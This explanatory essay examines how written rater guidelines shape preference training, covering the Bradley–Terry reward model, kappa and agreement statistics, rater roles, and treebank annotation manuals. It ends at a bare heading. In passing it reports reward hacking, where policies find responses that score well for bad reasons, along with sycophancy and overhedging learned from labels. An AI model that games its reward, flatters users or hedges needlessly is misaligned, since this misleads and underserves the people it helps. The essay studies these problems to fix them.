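# Auditing annotation guidelines as a source of value errors in preference training

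## How written instructions to raters enter preference training

Preference training steers a language model towards responses that someone has judged better than the alternatives. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A model with only pretraining can continue almost any passage, including an abusive or false one, and has no particular tendency towards the continuation a user would want. Companies therefore collect judgements on pairs of responses and train the model further on those judgements. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

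Raters are the people who judge responses; the literature also calls them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. They work from a guideline, meaning the written instructions, examples and rulings in which the company sets out which responses count as better. A language model that does the same job from a similar text is an AI grader. Like other workplace documents, guidelines often have defects. They may omit a common situation, contain a rule that its writers would reject if they saw it applied, or change halfway through the project. Raters who faithfully follow a defective guideline produce defective labels, and the model learns from those labels. Auditing a guideline means looking for such defects in the text and finding out whether they affected the model.

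### One judgement, followed through

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank several responses to the same prompt. If more than one person judged the same responses, the developer then combines their rankings. Next, the developer trains a reward model on the result, which gives any response a score. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the language model, called the policy, more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Before these four steps, the company decides how its model should behave, now often in a separate document called a model specification, and somebody turns that decision into a guideline for the raters.

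With InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, we can trace a single instruction most of the way into preference training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Among other things, they instructed labelers to reward epistemic humility, or openness about what one does not know. Suppose a labeler following that instruction compares two responses to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The first response is that the pumpkin explodes. The labeler would prefer the second, which lists possible outcomes after explaining that nobody can tell which will occur because too much depends on the cannonball's size, weight and density.

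The developer now stores the labeler's judgment that the second response to this prompt beat the first, but not the reason for it. After many such comparisons, the reward model gives hedged answers higher scores, and training for high scores makes the policy hedge more. InstructGPT hedged in this way when answering a question about a cannonball and a pumpkin, although, as Ouyang and colleagues remark, the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that the humility instruction was part of the cause. Confirming this would require training a second model on labels from people who never saw the instruction, and the same paper lists the effect of different instruction sets among the matters that need more study.

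A preference label holds less information than the rater's judgement. In Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark how strongly they preferred a response, but then discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, adds that the winning response only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every response is wrong.

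### From labels to scores, and from scores to behaviour

The reward model rests on a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for inferring strengths from the outcomes of paired contests:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two responses, and $r(x,A)$ is the score, or reward, of response $A$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance.

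The developer does not know the scores in advance and works backwards from the labels, looking for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. In practice that means minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ the one that lost, $\theta$ the adjustable parameters of the reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. To gather comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs for each prompt.

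Now suppose labelers given the humility instruction choose the hedged answer in 73 of 100 similar cases. The best-fitting scores then put hedging one point ahead. If OpenAI had written the same instruction more forcefully, and labelers had chosen the hedged answer 95 times, its lead would be about three points. When the rule is wrong, clear wording and obedient labelers make the error larger.

The last step adjusts the policy to maximise

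$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $P$ is the collection of training prompts, $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the model before this step. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by $\beta$. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy optimised against it without limit will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Even with the penalty, optimisation can turn a small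 advantage in score into a large change in behaviour. For the main version of InstructGPT, OpenAI added a third term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well, because the training had made it worse at some other tasks.

None of these formulas includes the guideline. The reward model receives a prompt, two responses and a winner. The text that led the rater to choose that winner is hidden context, meaning that it affected the label but the reward model never receives it. There are exceptions, such as the reward model in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which was trained for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and takes a written rule as part of its input to estimate whether a response breaks it. Other methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons without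 a separate reward model, but the guideline still enters only through the labels.

### What guidelines look like

The instructions for InstructGPT remain a much-cited public example. OpenAI asked labelers to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. Being helpful includes answering the question the user meant to ask, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. Being truthful includes correcting a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should say that she didn't, rather than that the matter is unclear. When the three criteria conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually come before helpfulness. The exception is when one output is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes domain such as medical advice or loan applications. In borderline cases,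 labelers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and to use their best judgement. They also had to decide for themselves what counted as "much more" or "only slightly".

OpenAI used this text for the final evaluations, however, so it was not the source of InstructGPT's behaviour. While collecting the training labels, OpenAI had used a different order of priorities, telling labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Putting truthfulness and harmlessness first raised questions about when a model should refuse, which Ouyang and colleagues left for later work. The researchers also amended the instructions when they proved confusing or inconsistent, and dropped a question on whether an output was "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They answered questions about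 edge cases in a chat room shared with about 40 contractors. An auditor of InstructGPT would therefore need the chat log and the version of the instructions in force on the day of each label.

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, without defining the words for them. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller dataset with heavier checking. But at one stage roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Crowdworkers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. Leaving a word undefined is also a decision about content, because the most prolific raters then determine what it means.

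Even so, Anthropic gave crowdworkers a page of more detailed instructions. It told them never to reward invented facts, websites or statistics, to favour politeness, and to expect a polite refusal of anything highly inappropriate. One example concerns the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. An exact fare of $317 is "a terrible response" because the assistant can't know it, while a rough estimate that admits this is good. Anthropic also sent further suggestions over Slack, to selected workers only, advising them to count factual inaccuracy on important questions as a form of harm. Two workers on the same project could therefore have been given different instructions.

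Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried to make their guideline less vague by splitting it into 23 short rules, each of which a rater could understand without reading the others. A rater saw one rule, tried to get the model, Sparrow, to break it, and then recorded whether it had. One rule forbids financial advice but adds in brackets that general questions about investment are fine. Glaese and colleagues conceded that some requirements of good behaviour were still ambiguous or under-specified.

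These documents are now four years old, and little of comparable detail has come out since. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process. The best recent view comes from a leak covered in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September report for the news site 404 Media. The report describes guides that OpenAI's contractors use when they review real ChatGPT conversations. The contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. One guide describes an excellent response as one that grasps the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Part of the contractors' job is also to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them. The passages Cox quotes leave contractors to judge when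 warmth becomes flattery.

The scale has changed too. An internal document obtained by Cox (2026) and reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* shows that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the work of others. Researchers can talk through hard cases with 40 people in a chat room, but with ten thousand they have to rely mostly on the written instructions.

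### AI graders and the mix of labels

Language models now do much of the judging. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) set the pattern. Human raters still supplied the labels for helpfulness, but a language model, working from a short list of written principles, chose the less harmful of two responses. Some developers go further and compute part of the reward from written rules. Replacing human raters with a model leaves the form of the comparisons and the mathematics unchanged, but it changes how the instructions affect the labels. Human raters vary in whether they forget a rule, ask about it, or quietly correct it with common sense. An AI grader has the text in its prompt at every judgement and tends to read it the same way each time, so a single bad sentence can bias the whole dataset.

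Lambert, writing in 2026, says the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, though he expects the AI share to grow and notes that many new teams skip human data because of its cost. Developers have disclosed little more. OpenAI has acknowledged that contractors review conversations, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it too uses human review to improve its models. Companies still spend substantial sums on human labels. The buyer and a data vendor first agree on instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and the two sides use the first weeks to narrow down what they want.

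Even a company's own count of its human labels may be wrong. OpenAI's vendors forbid contractors to use AI for the work, but the contractors who spoke to Cox said people were frequently dismissed for using it anyway. When a contractor has a chatbot do the judging, the label comes from an unknown model with an unknown prompt, and the guideline may not have influenced it.

### Value errors, guideline faults and rater mistakes

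A value error is a systematic preference in a trained model that the people entitled to set its behaviour would reject on reflection. One example is InstructGPT's habit of hedging on simple questions, which OpenAI's researchers listed among the model's mistakes. The definition includes "on reflection" because the people who reject the habit may have written the instruction that produced it.

A guideline fault is a defect in the text: a gap, an ambiguity, a conflict between rules, a wrong rule, a misleading example, or a mix of versions. A worker for the data company Outlier told Nieman Lab that when she rates a chatbot's cover letter against a rubric, she checks that it includes the experiences specified in the job description, makes grammatical sense and has the right tone. A rubric with only those checks would have a gap, because a letter claiming experience the applicant never had would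 pass.

A rater mistake is a label that departs from a clear guideline. Anthropic warned crowdworkers that its model made up web links and told them to treat any link with great suspicion, but Bai and colleagues found that the workers often preferred responses with links that did not work. Raters can also depart from a guideline deliberately. One contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or picking the worst one on purpose.

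Rater mistakes and faulty guidelines need different remedies. A company can reduce rater mistakes by training its raters better, checking their work and dismissing the careless. If the guideline is at fault, the same measures make the result worse, because the raters then apply the faulty text more consistently. Random choices move the win rate towards one half and so shrink the gap in scores, whereas a wrong rule shifts many labels in the same direction. A single stored comparison looks the same in either case, so the company has to find the cause by other means.

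## What a label is meant to record, and what agreement between raters shows

A company that doubts its labels often starts by giving the same comparisons to several raters and counting how often they agree. It has to know what it wanted the labels to record before it can interpret the count. Suppose two raters disagree about whether a joke is offensive. At least one is mistaken if the company wanted them to apply its policy, but both may be correct if it wanted to learn how people react to the joke.

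### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In the *extension* role, they judge each case as the designers would if they had the time. In the *evidence* role, they tell the designers something the designers don't know, which may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what a community believes or prefers. In the *authority* role, they decide how the model should behave, and their decision gives the designers a reason to comply even if the designers disagree with it. Coyne doubts that a lone contractor could have this authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the company has agreed, at least implicitly, to respect its decisions.

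Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about people with a rural accent. The company asks 100 raters whether the joke is offensive, and 35 say yes.

If the raters are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can look at the joke and decide the correct label. If the policy allows jokes about accents unless they call the speakers stupid, and this joke doesn't, the 35 labels are errors, and changing them loses nothing the company wanted to record. The company should still find out why a third of its raters misapplied the policy, because its wording may be unclear.

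If the company wanted evidence about how people react to the joke, the 35 labels are part of the answer. Changing them would turn a finding that about a third of people take offence into a finding that nobody does. A rater may have misread the joke or pressed the wrong button, but only the rater can confirm that, and the designers' opinion of the joke is irrelevant. If the company had instead asked whether *most people* would find the joke offensive, and a good survey showed that most do not, the 35 labels would be wrong.

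Raters may also know something the designers don't. For example, the punchline may contain a word that the designers think is harmless dialect but that five raters from the region recognise as an insult. Overruling those five, or settling the label by majority vote, discards the information the company most needed.

Finally, suppose the company had recruited the 100 as a representative panel and asked them whether the chatbot should be allowed to tell the joke. They vote 65 to 35 in favour, and the company forbids it anyway. The company has then taken back a decision it had handed to the panel. It hasn't corrected an error, and it hasn't lost any information either, because it knows the result of the vote.

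The choice of role also affects the reward model. Suppose raters compare the joke with a polite refusal and 65 of 100 prefer the joke. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model fits these labels best when it scores the joke $\ln(65/35)$, or about 0.6 points, above the refusal. If the company replaces the minority's labels with the majority's, all 100 labels favor the joke, and on that pair alone the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. Coyne therefore recommends keeping the proportions when the target is a community's preferences, but thinks a single winning answer is usually enough when raters are extending the designers' views.

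In Coyne's view, offensiveness calls for evidence about community standards, while a chatbot's tone suits extension because it is mostly the company's own business. Whether a chatbot should take sides on a political controversy is a matter for authority. These assignments are debatable. A company might reasonably say that it is responsible for its product, so it should decide which jokes the product tells, and Coyne accepts that extension has the advantage of keeping responsibility with the developer. The disagreement matters to an audit because the choice among the three roles determines who is entitled to set the model's behaviour, and therefore what counts as a value error.

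Developers have often mixed the roles they give raters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT was aligned to the researchers' own preferences, and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But they also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech for different groups, which makes more sense if raters are supplying their own knowledge. Their instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left open whose idea of harmlessness to use. Some raters may guess at company policy while others report their own reactions or estimate the public's. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why agreement in preference data is often low. Adding more rules about harmful content would not fill this gap in the guideline.

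### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, similarly distinguish prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Raters following a prescriptive guideline apply one stated belief, whether or not they share it, while raters following a descriptive guideline report their own beliefs. Prescriptive labels suit a social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy, and descriptive labels suit a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary. Röttger and colleagues argue that the creators of most datasets did not deliberately choose either approach, so the labels neither reflect one view consistently nor record the range of views in a usable way.

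To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement as a percentage and by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
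| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guideline | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group had the official-sounding question and a definition, yet its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinions. Raters within each group also disagreed about much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views. A company that gives raters a one-line definition of "harmful" may therefore think it is applying a policy when it is collecting its contractors' personal opinions.

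In a prescriptive project, disagreement is a reason to investigate, because either the raters misapplied the guideline or the guideline was inadequate. In a descriptive project, disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, so a company can use an agreement score to gauge how contested the subject is, but not to judge whether its raters were careful or its data good.

The prescriptive group's kappa of 0.78 shows that a detailed guideline can lead 20 people to nearly the same answers. Their agreement would have been just as high if the guideline had defined hate speech badly. The task was also simpler than most preference work, because raters answered a yes-or-no question about a short post instead of choosing between two long responses that differ in many ways.

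### Asking about features and asking about violations

Even when a guideline defines a violation exactly, raters' answers depend on whether they know they are judging one. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group never saw the code and only reported whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of the three. Another group read the code, judged directly whether the meal or comment broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. For each code, the researchers used 2,000 images or texts and collected 20 judgements of each under both conditions.

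The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The share of participants whose answers amounted to a violation differed on average by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew they were judging a violation were less likely to report the feature itself. The gap was often wider in contested cases. Among meals on which at least 20% of the first group had disagreed with the rest, about 63% received significantly different verdicts from the two groups.

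Missing context doesn't explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues told another group the purpose of the features (for example, that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school) and still found a significant difference. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, but they did not test that explanation.

The difference also affected models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of violation. Training on the feature labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the data, and it made the classifiers predict too many violations. Companies that use rubrics must also choose which question to ask raters. If raters tick features and a program calculates which response was worse, the result may be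 stricter than if the raters had judged the violation themselves. However, the experiment used images and short comments, so the size of the effect on comparisons between chatbot responses is unknown.

Balagopalan and colleagues use the word "descriptive" more broadly than Röttger and colleagues. They apply it to both of Röttger's kinds of guideline, because even the annotators with the detailed guideline were deciding whether a post was hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's rules. An auditor who finds the word in a dataset's documentation needs to see the question put to raters.

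### What kappa measures

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who choose between responses by tossing coins will agree half the time. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged researchers who analyse dialogue to correct for this with the kappa statistic. Cohen's kappa, the usual version for two raters, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of cases in which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the proportion in which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Complete agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

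Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons and agree on 95. One chooses the left-hand response 50 times and the other 51 times. By chance, both would choose left in $0.50 \times 0.51 = 0.255$ of cases and both would choose right in $0.50 \times 0.49 = 0.245$, so the expected chance agreement is $p_e = 0.50$. Kappa is then $(0.95 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.90$, which most researchers would consider excellent.

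Now suppose the guideline told both raters to prefer whichever response admits more uncertainty. In 40 of the 100 comparisons, the question has a clear answer that the company would, on reflection, want the model to give. Both raters follow the rule, so each produces around 40 wrong labels. Kappa is still 0.90, because the formula doesn't include the correct labels.

When the company notices, it revises the rule so that raters reward hedging only when the answer is uncertain. Raters now have to decide which answers are uncertain, and they disagree on 15 comparisons, so kappa falls to $(0.85 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70$. Exactly one rater is wrong in each disputed case, so if they are right wherever they agree, they average 7.5 errors each. The labels are far better than before, but a company that watched only kappa would conclude that the revision had failed.

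Zaenen (2006), in *Mark-up Barking Up the Wrong Tree*, made the same complaint about text annotation. Suppose a researcher wants to mark every reference to the same thing with the same number, and tells annotators to give the word "Chicago" the same number wherever it appears. The annotators will agree almost perfectly, but they will have given the city the same number as the "Chicago" in "Chicago pizza", which people make and sell all over the United States.

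Kappa can also be very low when raters rarely disagree. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use what they remember about a user's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but two raters accepting pairs at those rates would agree just as often by chance, so kappa was 0. Their agreement on the ordinary pairs doesn't show whether they would recognise the same exceptions. A company that asks raters to flag rare violations will have the same problem and needs to look separately at the cases that at least one rater flagged.

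Agreement also depends on which responses are compared. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts agreed substantially more when comparing three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing six, several of which were similar. If a company's model improves and its sampled responses become harder to tell apart, agreement can fall even though the guideline and the raters are the same.

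Agreement on preference comparisons is usually modest. The 63% match between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers corresponds to a kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters who relabeled preference comparisons had a Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, of 0.25 and matched the original labels 59% of the time. Agreement this low would be alarming if the raters were meant to apply a single policy. But Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so much of their disagreement may be differences of opinion that it invited.

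### Random and patterned disagreement

Researchers in computational linguistics long treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof of good data and 0.67 as just tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace these thresholds to a 1980 remark by Klaus Krippendorff about testing whether two hand-coded variables are correlated. They argue that the thresholds don't carry over to machine learning. A learning algorithm can average out random errors, but it will learn errors that follow a pattern.

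Preference data with the same kappa can contain very different errors. Suppose two raters each choose the wrong response in 10% of comparisons, at random. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.81 + 0.01 = 82\%$ of cases, so kappa is 0.64. Two other raters never make random errors, but 18% of their comparisons are between a frank response and a flattering one. The company wants frankness. One rater always chooses the frank response and the other always chooses the flattering one, so they also agree 82% of the time and have a kappa of 0.64.

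With the random errors, frank responses still win 90% of their comparisons with flattering ones, and the reward model scores them about 2.2 points higher. With the patterned errors, each kind wins half the time, so the reward model scores them equally, even though this pair of raters produced slightly fewer wrong labels overall (9% against 10%). If the rater who likes flattery worked faster and supplied three quarters of the labels, flattering responses would win 75% of these comparisons and score about 1.1 points higher.

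Reidsma and Carletta tested the argument on simulated data, so they knew the correct labels. They generated 3,000 examples with five possible labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples. They measured its accuracy on the remaining 1,000 against both the corrupted labels, the only ones a real project would have, and the correct labels. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the relationship the network had to learn.

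When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network did better than it appeared to, because it often predicted the correct label where the test data contained a mistake. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and those errors were scored as correct because the test data contained the same overuse. With a very strong underlying relationship, the measured accuracy was too high only when kappa was below about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, this happened at kappa values that researchers considered tolerable, and with a weak one it could happen even above 0.8.

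A reward model's high test score, like high agreement between raters, can hide a bad guideline. If a company tests the model on comparisons labelled by the same raters and under the same guideline as the training data, a model that has learned a bad rule will score well for following it. To discover the problem, the company needs test labels from another source, such as the designers' own careful judgements.

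Reidsma and Carletta advise looking for patterns in disagreements by taking only the cases on which two coders differed and testing whether their labels are statistically related. When raters choose between just two responses, the test needs adapting, because raters who disagree always choose opposite ones. An auditor can instead check whether one rater's choices in disputed cases tend to favour, for example, the longer or more flattering response. No such test will find a pattern that all the raters share, because a bad rule that everyone follows causes no disagreement.

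### The 90% rule

Some projects have revised their instructions until agreement reached a target. *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) describes a large collection of text in which annotators recorded, among other things, the sense of each word in context. Earlier projects had used the fine distinctions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and annotators often disagreed about them. For OntoNotes, a linguist grouped the fine senses into broader ones, and two people labelled a sample of 50 sentences. If they agreed less than 90% of the time, the linguist revised the groups and clarified the definitions. Full annotation of a word began only after agreement reached 90%.

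WordNet had 22 senses for the verb "drive", which the OntoNotes linguists grouped into broader ones. One group, for operating or travelling in a vehicle, covers "drive a truck" and "drive to school". Another, for forcing something into a position or stance, covers "drive a nail" and "He drives me mad". Hovy and colleagues report that annotators became at least three times as productive. A program trained on the grouped senses identified verb senses with 86.3% accuracy, about 10% better than earlier work with the fine senses. Part of that gain must come from having fewer senses to choose from.

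Cinková, Holub and Kríž (2012), in *Managing Uncertainty in Semantic Tagging*, observe that a rule of this kind makes the agreement score the definition of right and wrong. Finer categories give more information but produce more disagreement, so a fixed target encourages a project to use coarse ones. A dictionary with one sense for every word would produce perfect agreement and no information. Hovy and colleagues also left out some difficult material. When annotators marked which phrases refer to the same thing, they skipped general references such as "officials" in "Later, officials reported", because it is often unclear whom such phrases refer to.

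The same could happen with a preference guideline. Raters would agree almost every time if told to choose the longer response, but they will often differ if told to choose the one that is "appropriately warm", as in the OpenAI guide that 404 Media described. A company with an agreement target therefore has a reason to replace warmth with something easier to check, such as whether the response opens with a greeting. Agreement would rise, but the reward model would learn to give higher scores to responses that open with a greeting.

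Still, there is a good argument for the rule. If two trained people can't apply a distinction in the same way, their labels won't reliably convey what the designers meant by it. In *The Annotation Conundrum*, Liberman (2009) calls agreement on even simple linguistic tasks "shockingly low" unless projects spend a long time refining the guidelines and training the annotators. Projects usually improve agreement by discussing disputed cases and turning the rulings into principles for later ones. Liberman compares this process to the growth of common law, and it can take months and produce manuals of hundreds of pages. The danger is in using agreement as the only test of a revision. Designers can also judge a sample of responses themselves and check whether the raters' labels moved closer to their own after the change.

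Cinková and colleagues followed a less rigid procedure in their own work on English verbs. When agreement on a verb was low, they examined the confusions and revised the dictionary entry only if these pointed to a problem in it. A lexicographer then removed evident errors, and the researchers treated all remaining answers as equally acceptable, even where annotators disagreed.

High agreement can hide simple mistakes as well as lost distinctions. In OntoNotes, an adjudicator reviewed a label only if the two annotators had disagreed. In *Corpus Cleanup of Mistaken Agreement Using Word Sense Disambiguation*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2008) looked for cases in which both annotators had made the same mistake. They trained programs to predict word senses, and had a linguist check 687 cases in which the annotators agreed but a program predicted a different sense. The annotators were wrong in 42, or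 about 6%. In one sentence, about an executive with a background in "crisis management", both had labelled "management" as the people in charge instead of the activity. Yu and colleagues did not find the sentence difficult and suspected fatigue or habit. The 6% applies only to cases that a program had flagged, so the error rate among all agreed labels was probably much lower. A company could use the same method by having a senior reviewer check some of the comparisons on which its raters agree but its reward model predicts a different preference.

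### Asking the same rater twice

Agreement between raters is easier to interpret if the company also knows how often a rater gives the same item the same label twice, which researchers seldom measure. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 relevant ones that reported it. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts for four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their earlier answers 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary material.

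Preference comparisons may be no more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on strong ones. This makes the data cleaner but removes the close calls, where raters may depend most on a guideline's finer rules.

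A simple model gives one possible explanation for the 68% figure. Suppose a rater leans towards one response in every pair and chooses it 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Over two sessions, the rater will choose the favoured response twice in $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of cases and the other response twice in $0.2^2 = 4\%$, so the sessions match 68% of the time. Two different raters with the same leanings would also agree 68% of the time. A company might see them disagree on almost a third of comparisons and conclude that they have different values, even though the disagreement comes only from each rater's inconsistency.

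Other tasks give steadier results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Reversing the order helps because a rater who always favours the response on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Two studies in the review by Abercrombie and colleagues found that consistency declined as the time between ratings grew, and a repeat within the same session may only test memory.

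Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement together to find out why labels vary. If raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the raters may be careless. The idea is plausible, but their experiment did not confirm it. Two researchers classified each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these classifications showed no significant relation to the agreement figures. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The sample was small, so the idea may still work on a larger scale. An auditor who finds that raters consistently disagree has good reason to ask them how they read the rule, but can't yet infer the cause from the agreement figures.

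A rater who consistently follows a bad rule will agree with their own earlier labels. Likewise, an AI grader with random sampling turned off will nearly always repeat its answer to an identical prompt, even if its instructions are bad. A company can learn more by repeating the comparison with the responses in reverse order, because a grader that is applying the guideline should still choose the same response.

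## Telling a fault in the guideline from a rater's mistake: evidence from treebanks

To find out why two raters disagree, someone has to check whether the guideline gives an answer for the disputed case, because agreement figures don't show the cause. Linguists who build treebanks have been doing this since the 1990s. They often publish their manuals along with their data, so other people can repeat the check.

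A treebank is a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked the grammatical structure. They tag each word with its part of speech, such as noun or preposition, and usually group the words into phrases and the phrases into larger phrases, forming a tree. The blog post *Consistency in OntoNotes* shows the tree for a sentence that begins "Like many Heartland states, Iowa has had trouble keeping young people". A linguist labelled "Iowa" as the subject and the opening phrase as one of manner, and placed "young people" inside the phrase that starts with "keeping". Programs that analyse grammar learn from many such trees, much as a reward model learns from comparisons.

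### Prepositions and particles

*Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (Santorini, 1990), the manual for one of the best-known treebanks of English, assumes that annotators remember the parts of speech from high school. Most of the manual deals with words that could plausibly take either of two tags. For example, "off" is a particle in "She told off her friends", where it belongs with the verb, and a preposition in "She stepped off the train", where it belongs with "the train". Annotators can't tell the two apart by position, because "off" stands between a verb and a noun phrase in both sentences.

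Santorini gives annotators tests for telling particles from prepositions. A particle can usually move to the other side of the noun phrase ("She told her friends off"), but a preposition can't ("She stepped the train off"). A pronoun that replaces the noun phrase has to come before a particle ("told them off", not "told off them"). When these two tests conflict, the pronoun test takes precedence. "To run a bill up" sounds doubtful, which counts against a particle, but "to run it up" is fine and "to run up it" isn't, so "up" is a particle. Santorini also suggests looking for a related noun, such as "breakdown" from "break down", but warns that the absence of one doesn't prove the word is a preposition.

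The manual is less strict elsewhere. Annotators may record two tags when no test decides between them, as in "anchoring devices", which could be devices that anchor or devices for anchoring. For foreign words, Santorini tells them to use their judgement and gives three examples. "Yoga" counts as English, but "bête noire" and "persona non grata" don't. Santorini also tells annotators to report any question the manual doesn't cover, so that the next version can address it.

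Even so, the manual contains a conflict. On one page, hyphenated modifiers "should always be tagged as adjectives", but on the next, "Gramm-Rudman" in "the Gramm-Rudman Act" is a proper noun. Most readers would take the second rule as an exception to the first, but a reader who sees "always" has no reason to look for an exception.

### Errors that the guideline can't correct

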